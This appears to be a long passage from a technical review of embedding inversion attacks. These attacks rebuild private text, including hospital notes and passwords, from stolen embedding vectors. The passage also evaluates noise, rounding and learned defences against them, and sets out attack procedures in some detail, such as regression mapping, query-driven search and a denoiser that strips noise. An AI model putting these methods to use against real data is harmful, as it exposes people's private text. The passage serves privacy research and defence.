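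Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2Text on hospital notes, cut to 32 tokens, in which other researchers had replaced the removed patient names with invented ones. Vec2Text recovered 89% of the full names, although it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. Its first guess alone had found 11% of the names. It had been trained on Wikipedia, not on hospital notes.

This power took a lot of compute by the standards of later attacks. Morris and colleagues trained on 5 million passages, and their slowest model took about two days on four graphics cards. An attacker also has to train a new pair of models for every embedding model. When Elaasar and Lopes did this for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it took about 62 hours on five cards. If a card rents for a dollar an hour, that is about $300, which is very little for recovering the text of a stolen database, though a lot for a single sentence.

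### Working from a few leaked pairs

*Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024), or TEIA, covers attackers who can't query the victim's embedding model, perhaps because it is private. The attacker uses a small set of leaked text-embedding pairs, about 8,000 in the original tests, to train an imitation of the model. The attacker can then embed any amount of other text with the imitation and train a decoder on the results. A further training step makes the imitation's vectors hard to distinguish from the real ones, so that the decoder also works on stolen vectors.

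Raelijohn and colleagues report modest scores for TEIA on ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in order, here on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of questions and passages embedded by an OpenAI model, TEIA scored 0.22 and GEIA scored 0.14. On news articles, TEIA scored 0.13 and GEIA scored 0.06.

*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) cuts the number of pairs to 1,000 or fewer. The attacker first trains a generator to turn vectors from their own embedding model back into text. This takes 150,000 public texts and about three hours on one graphics card, and the same generator works for every victim. The attacker then converts the victim's vectors into vectors like those from the attacker's model.

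Chen and colleagues do this with ordinary linear regression. For each leaked text, the attacker has the victim's vector and can compute their own. The regression finds the matrix W that minimizes the total squared error between the victim's vectors multiplied by W and the attacker's vectors. This takes one calculation and no training. The attacker then multiplies each stolen vector by W and gives the result to the generator. The regression needs the matching texts as well as the leaked vectors, although Raelijohn and colleagues list ALGEN as requiring only the vectors.

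With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored a ROUGE-L of 0.41 on two OpenAI embedding models. Vec2Text, trained on the same number of pairs, scored below 0.18 on the four open models in the comparison. ALGEN's generator scored only 0.54 on the attacker's own vectors, which need no conversion, so a better generator would probably improve the attack. On OpenAI vectors, ALGEN recovered product names with an F1 of 0.53, organisations with 0.34 and dates with 0.14.

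Chen and colleagues also say that a single leaked pair is enough for a partly successful attack, because it gives a ROUGE-L of about 0.10. This claim is weak because, with one pair, the standard regression maps every stolen vector to a multiple of the leaked text's vector. The generator will therefore write much the same thing whatever the victim wrote. Random vectors scored 0.07, and common words in a stock sentence can account for the difference. The evidence is better from about 30 pairs, where the score passes 0.20.

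The attack can also work across languages. A generator trained on English wrote "a chemical compound composed of carbon" from the vector of a French phrase for an organic compound containing only carbon. Such a result scores close to zero on word-matching metrics, although an English-speaking attacker would find it more useful than the original French.

### Searching with no training

Zhang and colleagues' attack, ZSInvert, requires neither leaked pairs nor a trained inverter. The attacker has the stolen vector and can query the embedding model that made it. A language model writes a rough candidate in response to an open-ended prompt, and the attack steers it towards words that raise the cosine similarity between the candidate's embedding and the stolen vector. The model then repeatedly paraphrases and corrects the candidate, guided by the same similarity. ZSInvert rebuilt the gist of the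 email about St. Lucie County.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, combine this kind of search with ALGEN's regression. Their attacker starts with no pairs and collects them during the attack, while building the text one token at a time:

1. A small open language model proposes up to 1,000 next tokens, and the attacker embeds the resulting texts on their own computer with any open embedding model.
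2. The attacker sends the most promising texts to the victim's embedding model. The number falls as the sentence grows.
3. The returned vectors, paired with the attacker's own vectors for the same texts, go into a regression that converts one kind into the other. The attacker repeats the regression for each new token.
4. The regression gives an estimated vector for every candidate, including those the attacker never sent. The attacker scores each candidate on its closeness to the stolen vector and on how natural it is as language, and keeps the ten best.

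The score gives more weight to closeness as the regression becomes more accurate. The method suits unfamiliar subjects because the pairs come from guesses at the text under attack, whereas ALGEN's regression may be fitted to web pages when the victim's text is about medicine.

Kim and colleagues tested 200 web passages and 200 medical abstracts. On the medical abstracts, embedded with text-embedding-3-small, Zero2Text scored a ROUGE-L of 0.26, against 0.14 for ALGEN and 0.09 for Vec2Text. About 35% of the words it produced were in the original. From a passage about BACnet, a communication protocol for building automation, it recovered the protocol's name and purpose, and added that BACnet was the most widely used protocol in the industry.

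The comparison favors Zero2Text because Kim and colleagues gave each rival only 1,000 training pairs, taken from general web text, while Vec2Text was built for millions. A properly trained Vec2Text does far better on short passages. Zero2Text is meant for an attacker who has prepared nothing. It used an average of 2,180 queries per text, about 13,900 tokens in all, which would cost about a seventh of a cent at the 2023 price that Morris and colleagues quote. Kim and colleagues also got better scores by using a stronger local embedding model, which required no extra training, and Zero2Text still recovered text when they added moderate noise to the vectors.

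### Filling in all the words at once

The attacks described so far write from left to right, so an early mistake affects everything after it unless a later round repairs it. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoids this by starting with 32 blanks. A model with 78 million parameters fills in all positions in parallel and refines them over eight passes, with the stolen vector influencing every layer. The attacker needs to query the embedding model in advance, to make about 2 million training pairs, but not during the attack, so a provider watching for suspicious queries would see none when the attacker rebuilds a stolen text.

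Xiao announced a token accuracy of 81.3% for the open embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and between 75% and 79% for two others. At 81.3%, a 32-token text has about six wrong tokens on average, whereas Vec2Text at its best recovered 92% of such texts exactly. The comparison is rough because the embedding models differed. Xiao's attack needs far fewer steps than Vec2Text, but there is no sign yet that it is more accurate.

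The table shows how the attacks divide the work between preparation and querying.

| Attack | Text and vector pairs needed beforehand | Queries to the victim's embedding model for each stolen vector |
|---|---|---|
| GEIA | about 100,000 | none |
| Vec2Text | about 5 million | 3,144 on average in the test by Kim and colleagues |
| TEIA | about 8,000 | none |
| ALGEN | about 30 to 1,000 | none |
| ZSInvert | none | needed throughout the search |
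| Zero2Text | none | 2,180 on average |
| Diffusion | about 2 million | none |

### Commercial embedding models in late 2026

Elaasar and Lopes published the most recent measurements in November 2026. They retrained Vec2Text on 8.8 million web passages for each of three embedding models, two of them commercial, and attacked five kinds of text. They used 800 samples of each kind, all 60 to 80 characters long, which is about the length of a search query. The table shows the share of texts that the attack recovered word for word, ignoring capitals and stray spaces.

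| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General prompts | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrases of the general prompts | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of computer code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

Sampling error can't explain the large gaps, since with 800 samples the margin of error on 47.4% is about 3.5 points either way. But Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, and another run might give different figures. They also warn against ranking the embedding models by safety on this evidence, since a different attack might reverse the order. OpenAI's vectors have 1,536 numbers and GTR-base's have 768, but the models also differ in many other ways, so vector length isn't a proven cause of the gaps.

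The health figure needs the most care because the prompts are questions and instructions containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not patient records. Many probably follow stock patterns, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease, which a language model can complete easily. Elaasar and Lopes did not run the attack on shuffled or missing vectors, so they can't separate the vector's contribution from the model's knowledge of English. No language model could often guess a 70-character prompt word for word without the vector, so the vector must supply most of the information. But familiar phrasing may explain why health prompts were twice as easy to reconstruct as general ones.

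The figures likely understate what a patient attacker could do. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds of correction with one candidate, while Morris and colleagues found that keeping several candidates produced two to six times as many exact matches. Elaasar and Lopes say their results do not set an upper limit on the attack.

### Longer texts

Length is the best protection for an embedding without noise. On web passages embedded with ada-002, an earlier OpenAI model, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts exactly but only 8.0% of texts averaging 81 tokens. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) at the University of Amsterdam repeated many of these experiments with the published attack models. The table compares their results with the original ones.

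| Texts | Average tokens | BLEU, Morris and colleagues | BLEU, Seputis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Signal-1M, a set of tweets | 24 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Climate-Fever, Wikipedia passages | 73 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia passages | 95 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| TREC-News, news articles | 128 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

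Seputis and colleagues attribute the differences to details missing from the original paper, including which version of the attack model and how many samples it used. The original tests sometimes used as few as 90 texts. Both sets of results fall steeply as the texts get longer.

Even so, an inexact reconstruction of a long text can reveal much of its content. At 81 tokens the F1 was still 0.84, so the attack recovered most of the words, and a reader could probably tell who and what the passage was about. The vector also seems to have room for longer texts. A text of 128 tokens from a 32,000-piece vocabulary takes at most about 1,900 bits, while an ada-002 vector stored at normal precision takes about 49,000. Not all of those bits carry information about the words, but Morris and colleagues found no evidence that different texts share the same vector, and they expect better attacks to recover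 longer texts. They tested no texts longer than 128 tokens, although companies often embed passages of several hundred tokens or more.

The reproduction also found that attack models work best near the length they were trained on. The model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered 4.8% of web passages cut to 32 tokens, while Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% with a model trained for that length, which they never released. The 128-token model rebuilt 16-token Quora questions almost perfectly, so length alone doesn't explain its poor result on the web passages. Unlike the Quora questions, those passages were cut off at the token limit, and a model that had seen mostly complete passages may have handled such fragments badly. An attacker who doesn't know the length can train several models and keep the reconstruction with the highest cosine similarity to the target embedding.

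### Unfamiliar text and passwords

Subject matter also affects recovery, though less than length does. ALGEN's scores fell by about a quarter when Chen and colleagues trained the generator on general web text and attacked passages from a search benchmark. Vec2Text had trained on MS MARCO and scored higher there than on Climate-Fever, although the passages in the two datasets are almost equally long. The gap was 0.15 in the original tests but only 0.03 in the reproduction.

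Passwords are a harder test, because a language model can contribute little to guessing them. Seputis and colleagues took 1,000 passwords at each of three strengths from a real 2015 leak, embedded each one by itself and ran Vec2Text without any extra training. On ada-002 vectors it recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "mafia4", 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. Some of the hard passwords contained recognisable words rather than being purely random. The 4% still matters to anyone who embeds login details, because any random string that the attack recovers exactly must have come from the vector. Seputis and colleagues did not test passwords inside longer messages, which would presumably be harder to recover.

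On GTR-base the attack recovered no passwords. Seputis and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the attack model had less training data. Another possibility is that Morris and colleagues trained it only on passages cut to 32 tokens, so it may never have learned to stop after four tokens.

### Unknown embedding models

An attacker who doesn't know which model made the vectors can't use Vec2Text, ZSInvert, Zero2Text or Xiao's attack, all of which involve querying that model. The length of the vector narrows the possibilities, since mistral-embed produces 1,024 numbers, but text-embedding-3-small and ada-002 both produce 1,536. An attacker who has one text and its vector could usually identify the model by embedding the text with each candidate and seeing which vector matches.

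If the model is private, that check is useless, and the attacker has to rely on leaked pairs. ALGEN works without knowing the model's name, and it also works against simple ways of disguising a known model. Chen and colleagues shuffled the coordinates of every vector in the same secret order, and separately multiplied all the vectors by a secret matrix. On OpenAI's ada-002, ROUGE-L fell from 0.38 to 0.34 with shuffling and to 0.32 with the matrix. Both changes offer little protection because they are linear, so the regression can learn to undo them along with the rest of the conversion.

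Restricting access to the embedding model also offers limited protection. Raelijohn and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers copied embedding models, including commercial ones, by sending texts to the provider and training their own model on the returned vectors. An attacker with a good copy can use it to check guesses without sending the provider more queries.

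## Noise on sentence embeddings against attacks not built for it

Shuffling the coordinates of an embedding, or multiplying it by a secret matrix, barely slows an attacker who has some leaked pairs. Random noise is harder to undo because no fixed calculation reverses it. The main evidence that a little noise is enough comes from a short experiment that Morris and colleagues called a sanity check in their Vec2Text paper.

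### The original experiment

Morris and colleagues added Gaussian noise to GTR-base embeddings at four levels, from σ = 0.001 to σ = 1. At each level they measured how well the noisy embeddings worked for search and how well Vec2Text rebuilt the texts in ten rounds of correction. They scored search with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. The table gives averages over 16 search collections, with every text cut to 32 tokens.

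| σ | Search quality (NDCG@10) | BLEU of the rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 0.80 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

At σ = 0.01, the noise reduced search quality by 2% and cut BLEU to 13% of its original value. The body of the paper also reports that search is unharmed and BLEU falls by 10% at a noise level of 10⁻¹. This level must be a misprint for 10⁻³, because search had collapsed at 0.1.

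The 2% is an average. Search quality fell by about 6% on Robust04, a collection of news articles, and by 0.5% on Quora questions. The range of useful noise levels is also narrow, and Morris and colleagues tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1. Their formula adds noise to queries as well as documents, so the cosine between a query and a document includes the product of two noise vectors. For vectors of length 1, the noise causes an error in each cosine of about 0.01 at σ = 0.01 and about 0.3 at σ = 0.1. If a service added no noise to queries, the error at σ = 0.1 would fall to 0.1.

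### Why so little noise stopped Vec2Text

At σ = 0.01, anyone who comes up with the right candidate text can still use the noisy vector to identify it. Vec2Text failed at this noise level because of how it searches.

Vec2Text corrects a guess using the difference between the guess's embedding and the stolen one. Morris and colleagues trained it on clean vectors, where the first guess had an average cosine of 0.924 with the target, a distance of about 0.39. In the noise test, the attack compared a noisy target with noisy embeddings of its own guesses. Two independent noise vectors of length 0.28 are also about 0.39 apart, so even a perfect guess was as far from the target as an ordinary first guess. The model was trained only on differences caused by wrong words, so it probably replaced words that were right.

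Morris and colleagues recommended noise only as a defence against naive attacks, and noted that "training with noise could in theory help Vec2Text recover more accurately". They also warned that someone could still learn the clinical area or the treatment from the embedding of a patient's note even when the BLEU score is low.

### The reproduction, and rounding instead of noise

Seputis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 on five of the collections, with 1,000 queries and 1,000 documents from each. They found the same pattern, with the best compromise again at σ = 0.01. Their BLEU scores were lower than the original scores, probably because they chose collections that are harder to invert with Vec2Text. They used the published attack model, which Morris and colleagues had trained on clean vectors, so the agreement adds no evidence about attackers who expect noise.

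Seputis and colleagues wanted to avoid tuning the noise, since a badly chosen σ ruins search, so they tried quantisation, which stores each coordinate with fewer digits. One version divides the largest coordinate by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every coordinate to a whole number of steps. If the largest coordinate is 0.127, the step is 0.001 and 0.0364 becomes 0.036. Each coordinate then fits in 8 bits instead of the usual 32. A second version, which spreads the steps over the range from the smallest coordinate to the largest, gave almost identical results.

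| Collection | Search quality: before → after rounding | BLEU: before → after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna | 0.281 → 0.281 | 0.59 → 0.19 |
| FiQA | 0.207 → 0.206 | 0.39 → 0.16 |
| NFCorpus | 0.246 → 0.245 | 0.63 → 0.21 |
| Quora | 0.844 → 0.844 | 0.36 → 0.27 |
| SciFact | 0.261 → 0.256 | 0.57 → 0.24 |

These falls are surprisingly large. In the example above, rounding changes each coordinate by about 0.0003 on average, a third of the change from Gaussian noise at σ = 0.001, which reduced Vec2Text's BLEU by only 10% in the original experiment. For vectors of length 1, the rounding error could not be much above the equivalent of σ = 0.002, whatever the largest coordinate. Something else in the setup may therefore have contributed. However, Seputis and colleagues cite an earlier reproduction by Zhuang and co-authors, who used different rounding methods and also found that quantisation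 weakened the attack.

Quantisation also gives no privacy guarantee, because it isn't random. An attacker who knows the method can embed a guess, round the result the same way and look for an exact match with the stolen vector. Adding random noise would prevent an exact match. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker could also train on rounded vectors and recover some of the lost detail.

### Noise with a formal guarantee

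The noise in these experiments had no stated ε. The simplest way to get an ε for a sentence embedding is to add multivariate Laplace noise to the whole vector, as for a word vector.

In *Sanitizing Sentence Embeddings (and Labels) for Local Differential Privacy*, Du, Yue and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on private text by adding noise to the sentence embeddings. The usual approach adds noise to the training updates of the whole language model, which is slow and inaccurate when the model is large. Their Purkayastha mechanism changes only the direction of a vector, since cosine similarity ignores length. It takes a unit vector and draws another at random, with a probability density proportional to e^(−ε·θ), where θ is the angle between the two in radians. This satisfies metric privacy with the angle as the distance.

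In practice the Purkayastha mechanism has nearly the same effect as Laplace noise. It favors small angles only weakly, and almost all directions in 768 dimensions are nearly at right angles to the original vector, so the preference makes little difference. The most likely angle has a tangent of (n − 2)/ε, where n is the number of dimensions. At ε = 10 that angle is 89.3 degrees, which leaves a cosine of 0.013 with the original vector. Laplace noise at ε = 10 is about 77 times as long as the vector and leaves the same cosine. When Tsai and colleagues compared the two methods on sentence pairs, the scores differed by less than half a point, but the Purkayastha mechanism took 33 milliseconds per vector and Laplace noise took 0.04.

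### Aiming the noise at a chosen secret

Both methods disturb the whole vector, although a user may want to hide only one kind of information. SPARSE, the method that Tsai and colleagues propose, works as follows:

1. The user names a concept by listing words, such as diseases or cities.
2. The defender collects sentences that contain these words and makes a copy of each with the words deleted.
3. A program learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every coordinate of the embedding. It trains a classifier to tell the original sentences from the copies using the weighted coordinates, and a penalty on each coordinate in use pushes unnecessary weights towards zero.
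4. The defender draws Laplace noise, stretches it along the coordinates with high weights and shrinks it along the others. The average squared length of the noise stays the same.

Learning the weights takes about 25 minutes for 10,000 sentences, and the defender does it only once per concept. Tsai and colleagues present the stretched noise as their own extension of the Laplace method, although Xu and colleagues had already used stretched noise on word vectors. The new part is learning the shape of the noise from a concept the user names.

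Tsai and colleagues tested SPARSE mainly on STS12, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. They measured utility as 100 times the correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarities of the noisy vectors. The secrets were names of people, places and organisations, and leakage was the percentage of these names that appeared anywhere in the text Vec2Text rebuilt.

| ε | Leakage, Laplace | Leakage, SPARSE | Utility, Laplace | Utility, SPARSE |
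|---|---|---|---|---|
| no noise | 60 | 60 | 74 | 74 |
| 40 | 48 | 48 | 74 | 74 |
| 20 | 38 | 37 | 72 | 73 |
| 10 | 22 | 19 | 61 | 65 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 29 | 34 |

Targeting the noise reduces leakage, but only slightly. Tsai and colleagues write that at ε = 10 the other methods achieve only a 22% reduction in leakage, but their table shows a reduction to 22%, three points more than with SPARSE. A fairer comparison holds utility fixed. Interpolation between the table's rows suggests that SPARSE would leak roughly 17% at the utility where Laplace noise leaks 22%. With either method, noise weak enough to preserve utility leaves more than a third of the names exposed.

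Results on other data varied. On Quora questions at ε = 10, leakage was 34% with SPARSE and 57% with Laplace noise. Search quality was 82 with SPARSE, compared with 70 for Laplace noise and 84 for clean vectors. On STS14, another set of rated sentence pairs, SPARSE leaked more than Laplace noise at ε = 20, 30 and 40, although Tsai and colleagues describe SPARSE as consistently better. The same ε also doesn't give the two methods the same privacy guarantee, because SPARSE measures distance differently.

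An older method, replacing each name in the text with another of the same kind before embedding it, may work as well as noise. Tsai and colleagues tested this on STS12 and got a utility of 64, and they assumed that it leaks nothing. They still ranked SPARSE higher because they divided the reduction in leakage by the loss of utility and used SPARSE at ε = 20, where 37% of the names leak. At ε = 10, SPARSE has a utility of 65 and leaks 19% of the names. By these figures, a user who cares only about names would do better to replace them in the text. Noise might still help protect secrets that a name-finding program misses, but the test doesn't measure this because the same kind of program chose the names to protect.

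The leakage score also misses secrets that the attack reveals in different words. In one example from hospital notes, SPARSE was meant to hide the disease in a sentence about a man with coronary disease and an earlier heart attack. From the protected vector, the attack produced "an active male with myocardial infarction, congestive heart disease". Tsai and colleagues count this as a success because the word "coronary" is missing. On the same notes, SPARSE cut the leakage of patients' sex from 88% to 28%. An attacker who ignored the vectors and always wrote "male" would probably be right about half the time, so the low score partly reflects a poor attack.

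### What ε = 10 means here

Tsai and colleagues took their values of ε from earlier work on word vectors and mention no rescaling. Their noise at ε = 10 should therefore be 77 times as long as a GTR-base embedding of length 1.

The reported utility is too high for the noise to have been that long. If both sentences had noise of that length, the cosine between the noisy vectors would be the true cosine divided by about 5,900, plus random variation of about 0.036. Its correlation with people's ratings would be practically zero, but Tsai and colleagues measured 61.

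Noise about as long as the embedding would give a score of that size, by a rough estimate that assumes the true cosines vary by about 0.1 from pair to pair. For vectors of length 1, that much noise implies an ε of around 700 instead of 10. The guarantee for two sentences 0.63 apart would then allow the odds to shift by a factor of about e⁴⁴⁰. If the original vectors were much longer than 1, ε could have been 10, but the exponent would be the same. The values of ε in the table therefore rank the noise levels within one experiment, but they don't describe the protection a user would get.

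Other tests show that strictly applying a small ε can make embeddings much less useful. Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025) tested Gaussian noise that satisfies ordinary local differential privacy with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ in *TextCrafter*. A classifier that sorts financial news into three kinds of sentiment was right 95.5% of the time on clean embeddings and 63% on the noisy ones. Its average F1 over the three kinds fell from 93 to 27 out of 100, about what a classifier would score by always giving the most common answer.

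### Attackers trained on the noise

Unlike Morris and colleagues, Tsai and colleagues retrained their attackers on noisy vectors. They further trained a published Vec2Text model on vectors from each defence separately, and did the same with GEIA. They also trained a word-guessing model like Song and Raghunathan's for each defence. The table shows the leakage on STS12 for all three attacks.

| Attack | No noise | Laplace, ε = 10 | Laplace, ε = 5 | SPARSE, ε = 5 |
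|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text | 60% | 22% | 7% | 4% |
| GEIA | 25% | 21% | 12% | 7% |
| Word guessing | 53% | 33% | 19% | 18% |

These attackers knew what noise to expect, so the results are better evidence than the original Vec2Text experiment, but they don't show what the best attacker could do. Tsai and colleagues name only one published Vec2Text model, the one that makes the first guess, so the test may have left out the rounds of correction that give Vec2Text most of its power. None of the three attacks includes a step to remove the noise before decoding.

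The word-guessing attack is the oldest and simplest, but it did best on noisy vectors, partly because its task is easier. It decides separately whether each sensitive word is present, and STS12 contains only 123 different names. Each decision depends on only a few directions in the embedding space, and the noise along any one direction is small. Suppose that mentioning Paris moves a sentence's vector by 0.2 in a particular direction. If the noise is as long as the vector, its standard deviation σ in that direction is about 0.04, and a detector with its threshold halfway, at 0.1, would miss fewer than one in a hundred sentences that mention Paris. In real sentences, the other words also move the vector, which makes detection harder, but the noise itself does little to hide a single word.

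Vec2Text and GEIA generate text from left to right, so an early mistake caused by noise can lead to a fluent sentence on another subject, which is unlikely to contain the secret name. In the word-guessing attack, an error affects only one word.

The leakage score also favours word guessing, because it counts the names an attack finds but doesn't penalise wrong guesses. This is reasonable if the attacker can use other information to check which names are right, but it exaggerates the danger if they can't. Even so, a defender who tested Laplace noise at ε = 5 only against Vec2Text would report that 7% of the names leak, although a three-layer network finds 19%.

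### Perturbations that a network learns

Some defenders train a neural network to alter each embedding, hoping to lose less utility than with random noise. *Eguard*, by Liu, Yao and colleagues, passes every embedding through a 24-layer network that outputs a protected version. The network is trained to reduce the mutual information between the protected vector and the text, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is also trained to maintain performance on a chosen task, such as judging sentiment, and to keep words distinct from their antonyms.

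The results look far better than those for random noise. On film reviews embedded with T5, an open model, the attacker's F1 fell from 94% to 5%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 94.3% to 93.8%. Two methods based on differential privacy left sentiment accuracy at 55% and 61%, where guessing would score about 50%.

Eguard has no differential privacy guarantee. Mutual information is an average over all texts, so it can be low even if the vector of one unusual text reveals everything. The training also relies on another neural network's estimate of mutual information, which approaches the true value from below. A low estimate could mean that little information is left or that the estimating network is too weak to find it. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that some network can make the estimate as accurate as desired, but the proof doesn't show that their trained network does.

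One of Liu and colleagues' own tests suggests that much of the content remains in the protected embeddings. A decoder trained to write summaries from the vectors scored 39.6 on ROUGE with the original embeddings and 38.3 with the protected ones. An attacker who trained a decoder in the same way could presumably get a summary of the victim's text, even if it recovered few of the exact words. The attacker would need protected vectors paired with suitable texts. The earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (2024), describes an attacker who makes such training data by running the defence model. Liu and colleagues report that Eguard withstands adaptive attacks, but this is hard to reconcile with the quality of the summaries.

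TextCrafter also uses a trained network, but it adds a change of fixed length ε to the embedding. The network proposes a random change and a reference direction. A program then removes the part of the change that lies along that direction and scales the rest to length ε. Tang and colleagues reward the network for keeping the vector near the original, making a classifier less likely to detect personal details in it, and moving it closer to the centre of a group of embeddings.

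This ε is the length of the change, so a larger value means more protection, whereas in differential privacy it means less. Tang and colleagues prove that the change always has this length, that it is perpendicular to the reference direction, and that the reward has a lower bound. None of these results limits how far an attacker's odds can shift, so their theorem does not guarantee metric privacy.

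In tests on financial news, a classifier was right 76% of the time on embeddings altered by a learned change of length 2.5, against 65% with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1, which has a length of about 2.8. Both methods kept the BLEU of Vec2Text's reconstructions below 0.03. The learned change therefore kept the embeddings more useful for the same apparent protection, though accuracy was still almost 20 points lower than on clean embeddings. Tang and colleagues criticise Gaussian noise because adaptive attackers soon filter it out, but they tested their own method only against Vec2Text.

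## Attacks that learn to remove the noise

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published DAEI (denoising-aware embedding inversion), an attack that filters out Gaussian noise before it rebuilds the text. It recovers most of the words of short texts from embeddings with σ = 0.01, the noise level that had nearly stopped Vec2Text. At that level, the embeddings of two sentences with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are about 63 standard deviations apart. The noisy vectors therefore still identified the texts, but attackers had lacked a good way to search for the words.

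### Noise on both sides of the comparison

Vec2Text improves a guess by comparing its embedding with the stolen one. Let z be the clean vector of the hidden text and g the clean vector of the guess. If the service adds fresh noise to every vector it returns, the attacker holds z + e₁ and g + e₂, and the difference between them is

(z − g) + (e₁ − e₂).

The correcting model needs the first bracket, which shows how the guess differs from the hidden text. The second bracket combines two independent noise vectors, so its variance in each coordinate is 2σ², twice that of a single noisy vector. In 768 dimensions with σ = 0.01, its length is about 0.39. Wang and colleagues call this the "Double Noise Trap".

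The problem gets worse as the guess improves, because z − g shrinks while the noise stays the same size. Suppose the attacker is choosing between the exact text and one whose embedding is 0.1 away, and picks the candidate nearer to the stolen vector. With clean candidate vectors, the attacker picks the wrong text about once in 3.5 million tries. With fresh noise on each candidate, the attacker is wrong about once in six tries.

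An attacker can remove much of the noise's effect without machine learning by sending each candidate 100 times and averaging the results. This cuts the noise on the candidates to a tenth, and the attacker then chooses wrongly between the two about once in 500,000 tries. Wang and colleagues mention that repeated queries would reveal nearly clean vectors for the attacker's own texts, but DAEI doesn't use repeated queries.

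### Training a denoiser without clean vectors

DAEI requires a value for σ. An attacker can assume the usual 0.01 or estimate σ from repeated queries. With ten vectors of the same text, the estimate of σ² is the sum of their squared deviations from the mean, divided by 768 × 9.

The obvious way to train a denoiser is to give it a noisy vector, compare its output with the clean one, and adjust it to reduce the squared error. The attacker in this scenario never sees a clean vector. A result that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981 gets round this. If the noise is Gaussian and σ is known, the following quantity equals the denoiser's squared error on average, although it contains no clean vector:

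‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² × div h(y) − nσ².

Here y is the noisy vector, h(y) is the denoiser's output, and n is the number of coordinates. The divergence, div h(y), adds up how much each output coordinate changes when the matching input coordinate changes slightly. The formula is called Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE.

The first term measures how far the denoiser moves the vector, which differs from the true error for two reasons. It includes the noise's squared length, nσ², which the last term subtracts. It is also lower when the denoiser copies some of the noise into its output, because that output lies closer to y. Stein proved that this reduction averages 2σ² times the divergence, so the middle term adds it back.

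The formula gives the correct error for two extreme denoisers, both of which training aims to improve on. If a denoiser returns its input unchanged, the first term is zero and the divergence is n, so the total is nσ², the average squared length of the noise. If it always returns the same vector, the divergence is zero and the formula gives, on average, the squared distance from that vector to the clean one.

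Computing the divergence exactly would take 768 derivatives for every vector. Wang and colleagues instead estimate it from five random directions, measuring how much the output moves along each direction when the input shifts slightly along it. The estimate is correct on average, and the errors mostly cancel over millions of training vectors.

DAEI trains its parts in four stages:

1. The attacker trains the denoiser on noisy vectors alone, using the formula. The denoiser is a small network that outputs a correction to add to the vector.
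2. The attacker passes noisy vectors through the denoiser and trains a Vec2Text generator to write the original text from the results.
3. The attacker trains the denoiser and the generator together, so that mistakes in the text also adjust the denoiser. When an adjustment would undo some of the denoising, the program removes the conflicting part.
4. The attacker trains the correcting model on denoised vectors. In the attack itself, both the stolen vector and the vector of each guess go through the denoiser before the comparison. Correction stops when a round raises the cosine similarity by less than 0.001.

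The denoiser removes surprisingly little noise. After the first stage, it cut the squared error by 29% on embeddings from GTR-base and by 24% on those from GTE-base, an open model of a different design. On GTR-base, the remaining error vector was about 84% as long as the original noise vector.

Most of the noise has to remain because the denoiser sees only one noisy copy of each embedding. In a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, a typical coordinate is about 0.036 in size and the noise on it is about 0.01. The best possible correction based on that coordinate alone removes about 7% of the squared error. The denoiser does better because real embeddings hardly vary in some directions, so a displacement in one of those directions is almost certainly noise. Wang and colleagues also estimated the number of independent directions in which an embedding's nearest neighbours spread out. The average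 was 47.65 for clean vectors and 51.15 for noisy ones, and it returned to 47.65 after the third stage.

The third stage made the denoised vectors slightly less accurate but easier to turn into text. Denoising the guess as well as the target probably also helps because, if the guess is right, any systematic error in the denoiser affects both vectors in the same way and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

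### How much text came back

The table compares DAEI with Vec2Text trained in three ways, all by Wang and colleagues, on texts similar to the training data. The noise is σ = 0.01.

| Attack | GTR-base: BLEU | GTR-base: F1 | GTE-base: BLEU | GTE-base: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text trained and tested on clean vectors | 0.625 | 0.87 | 0.439 | 0.76 |
| Vec2Text trained on clean vectors, tested on noisy ones | 0.135 | 0.50 | 0.085 | 0.32 |
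| Vec2Text trained and tested on noisy vectors | 0.192 | 0.58 | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| Denoiser without joint training | 0.362 | 0.72 | 0.269 | 0.59 |
| DAEI | 0.488 | 0.77 | 0.315 | 0.63 |

Retraining Vec2Text on noisy vectors barely helped, as Zhuang and co-authors had already found. DAEI recovered 78% of the clean BLEU score on GTR-base and 72% on GTE-base. The lower scores on GTE-base probably have little to do with noise, since the clean attack also did worse there. Wang and colleagues suggest that their generator suits GTR-base better because both are built on the language model T5.

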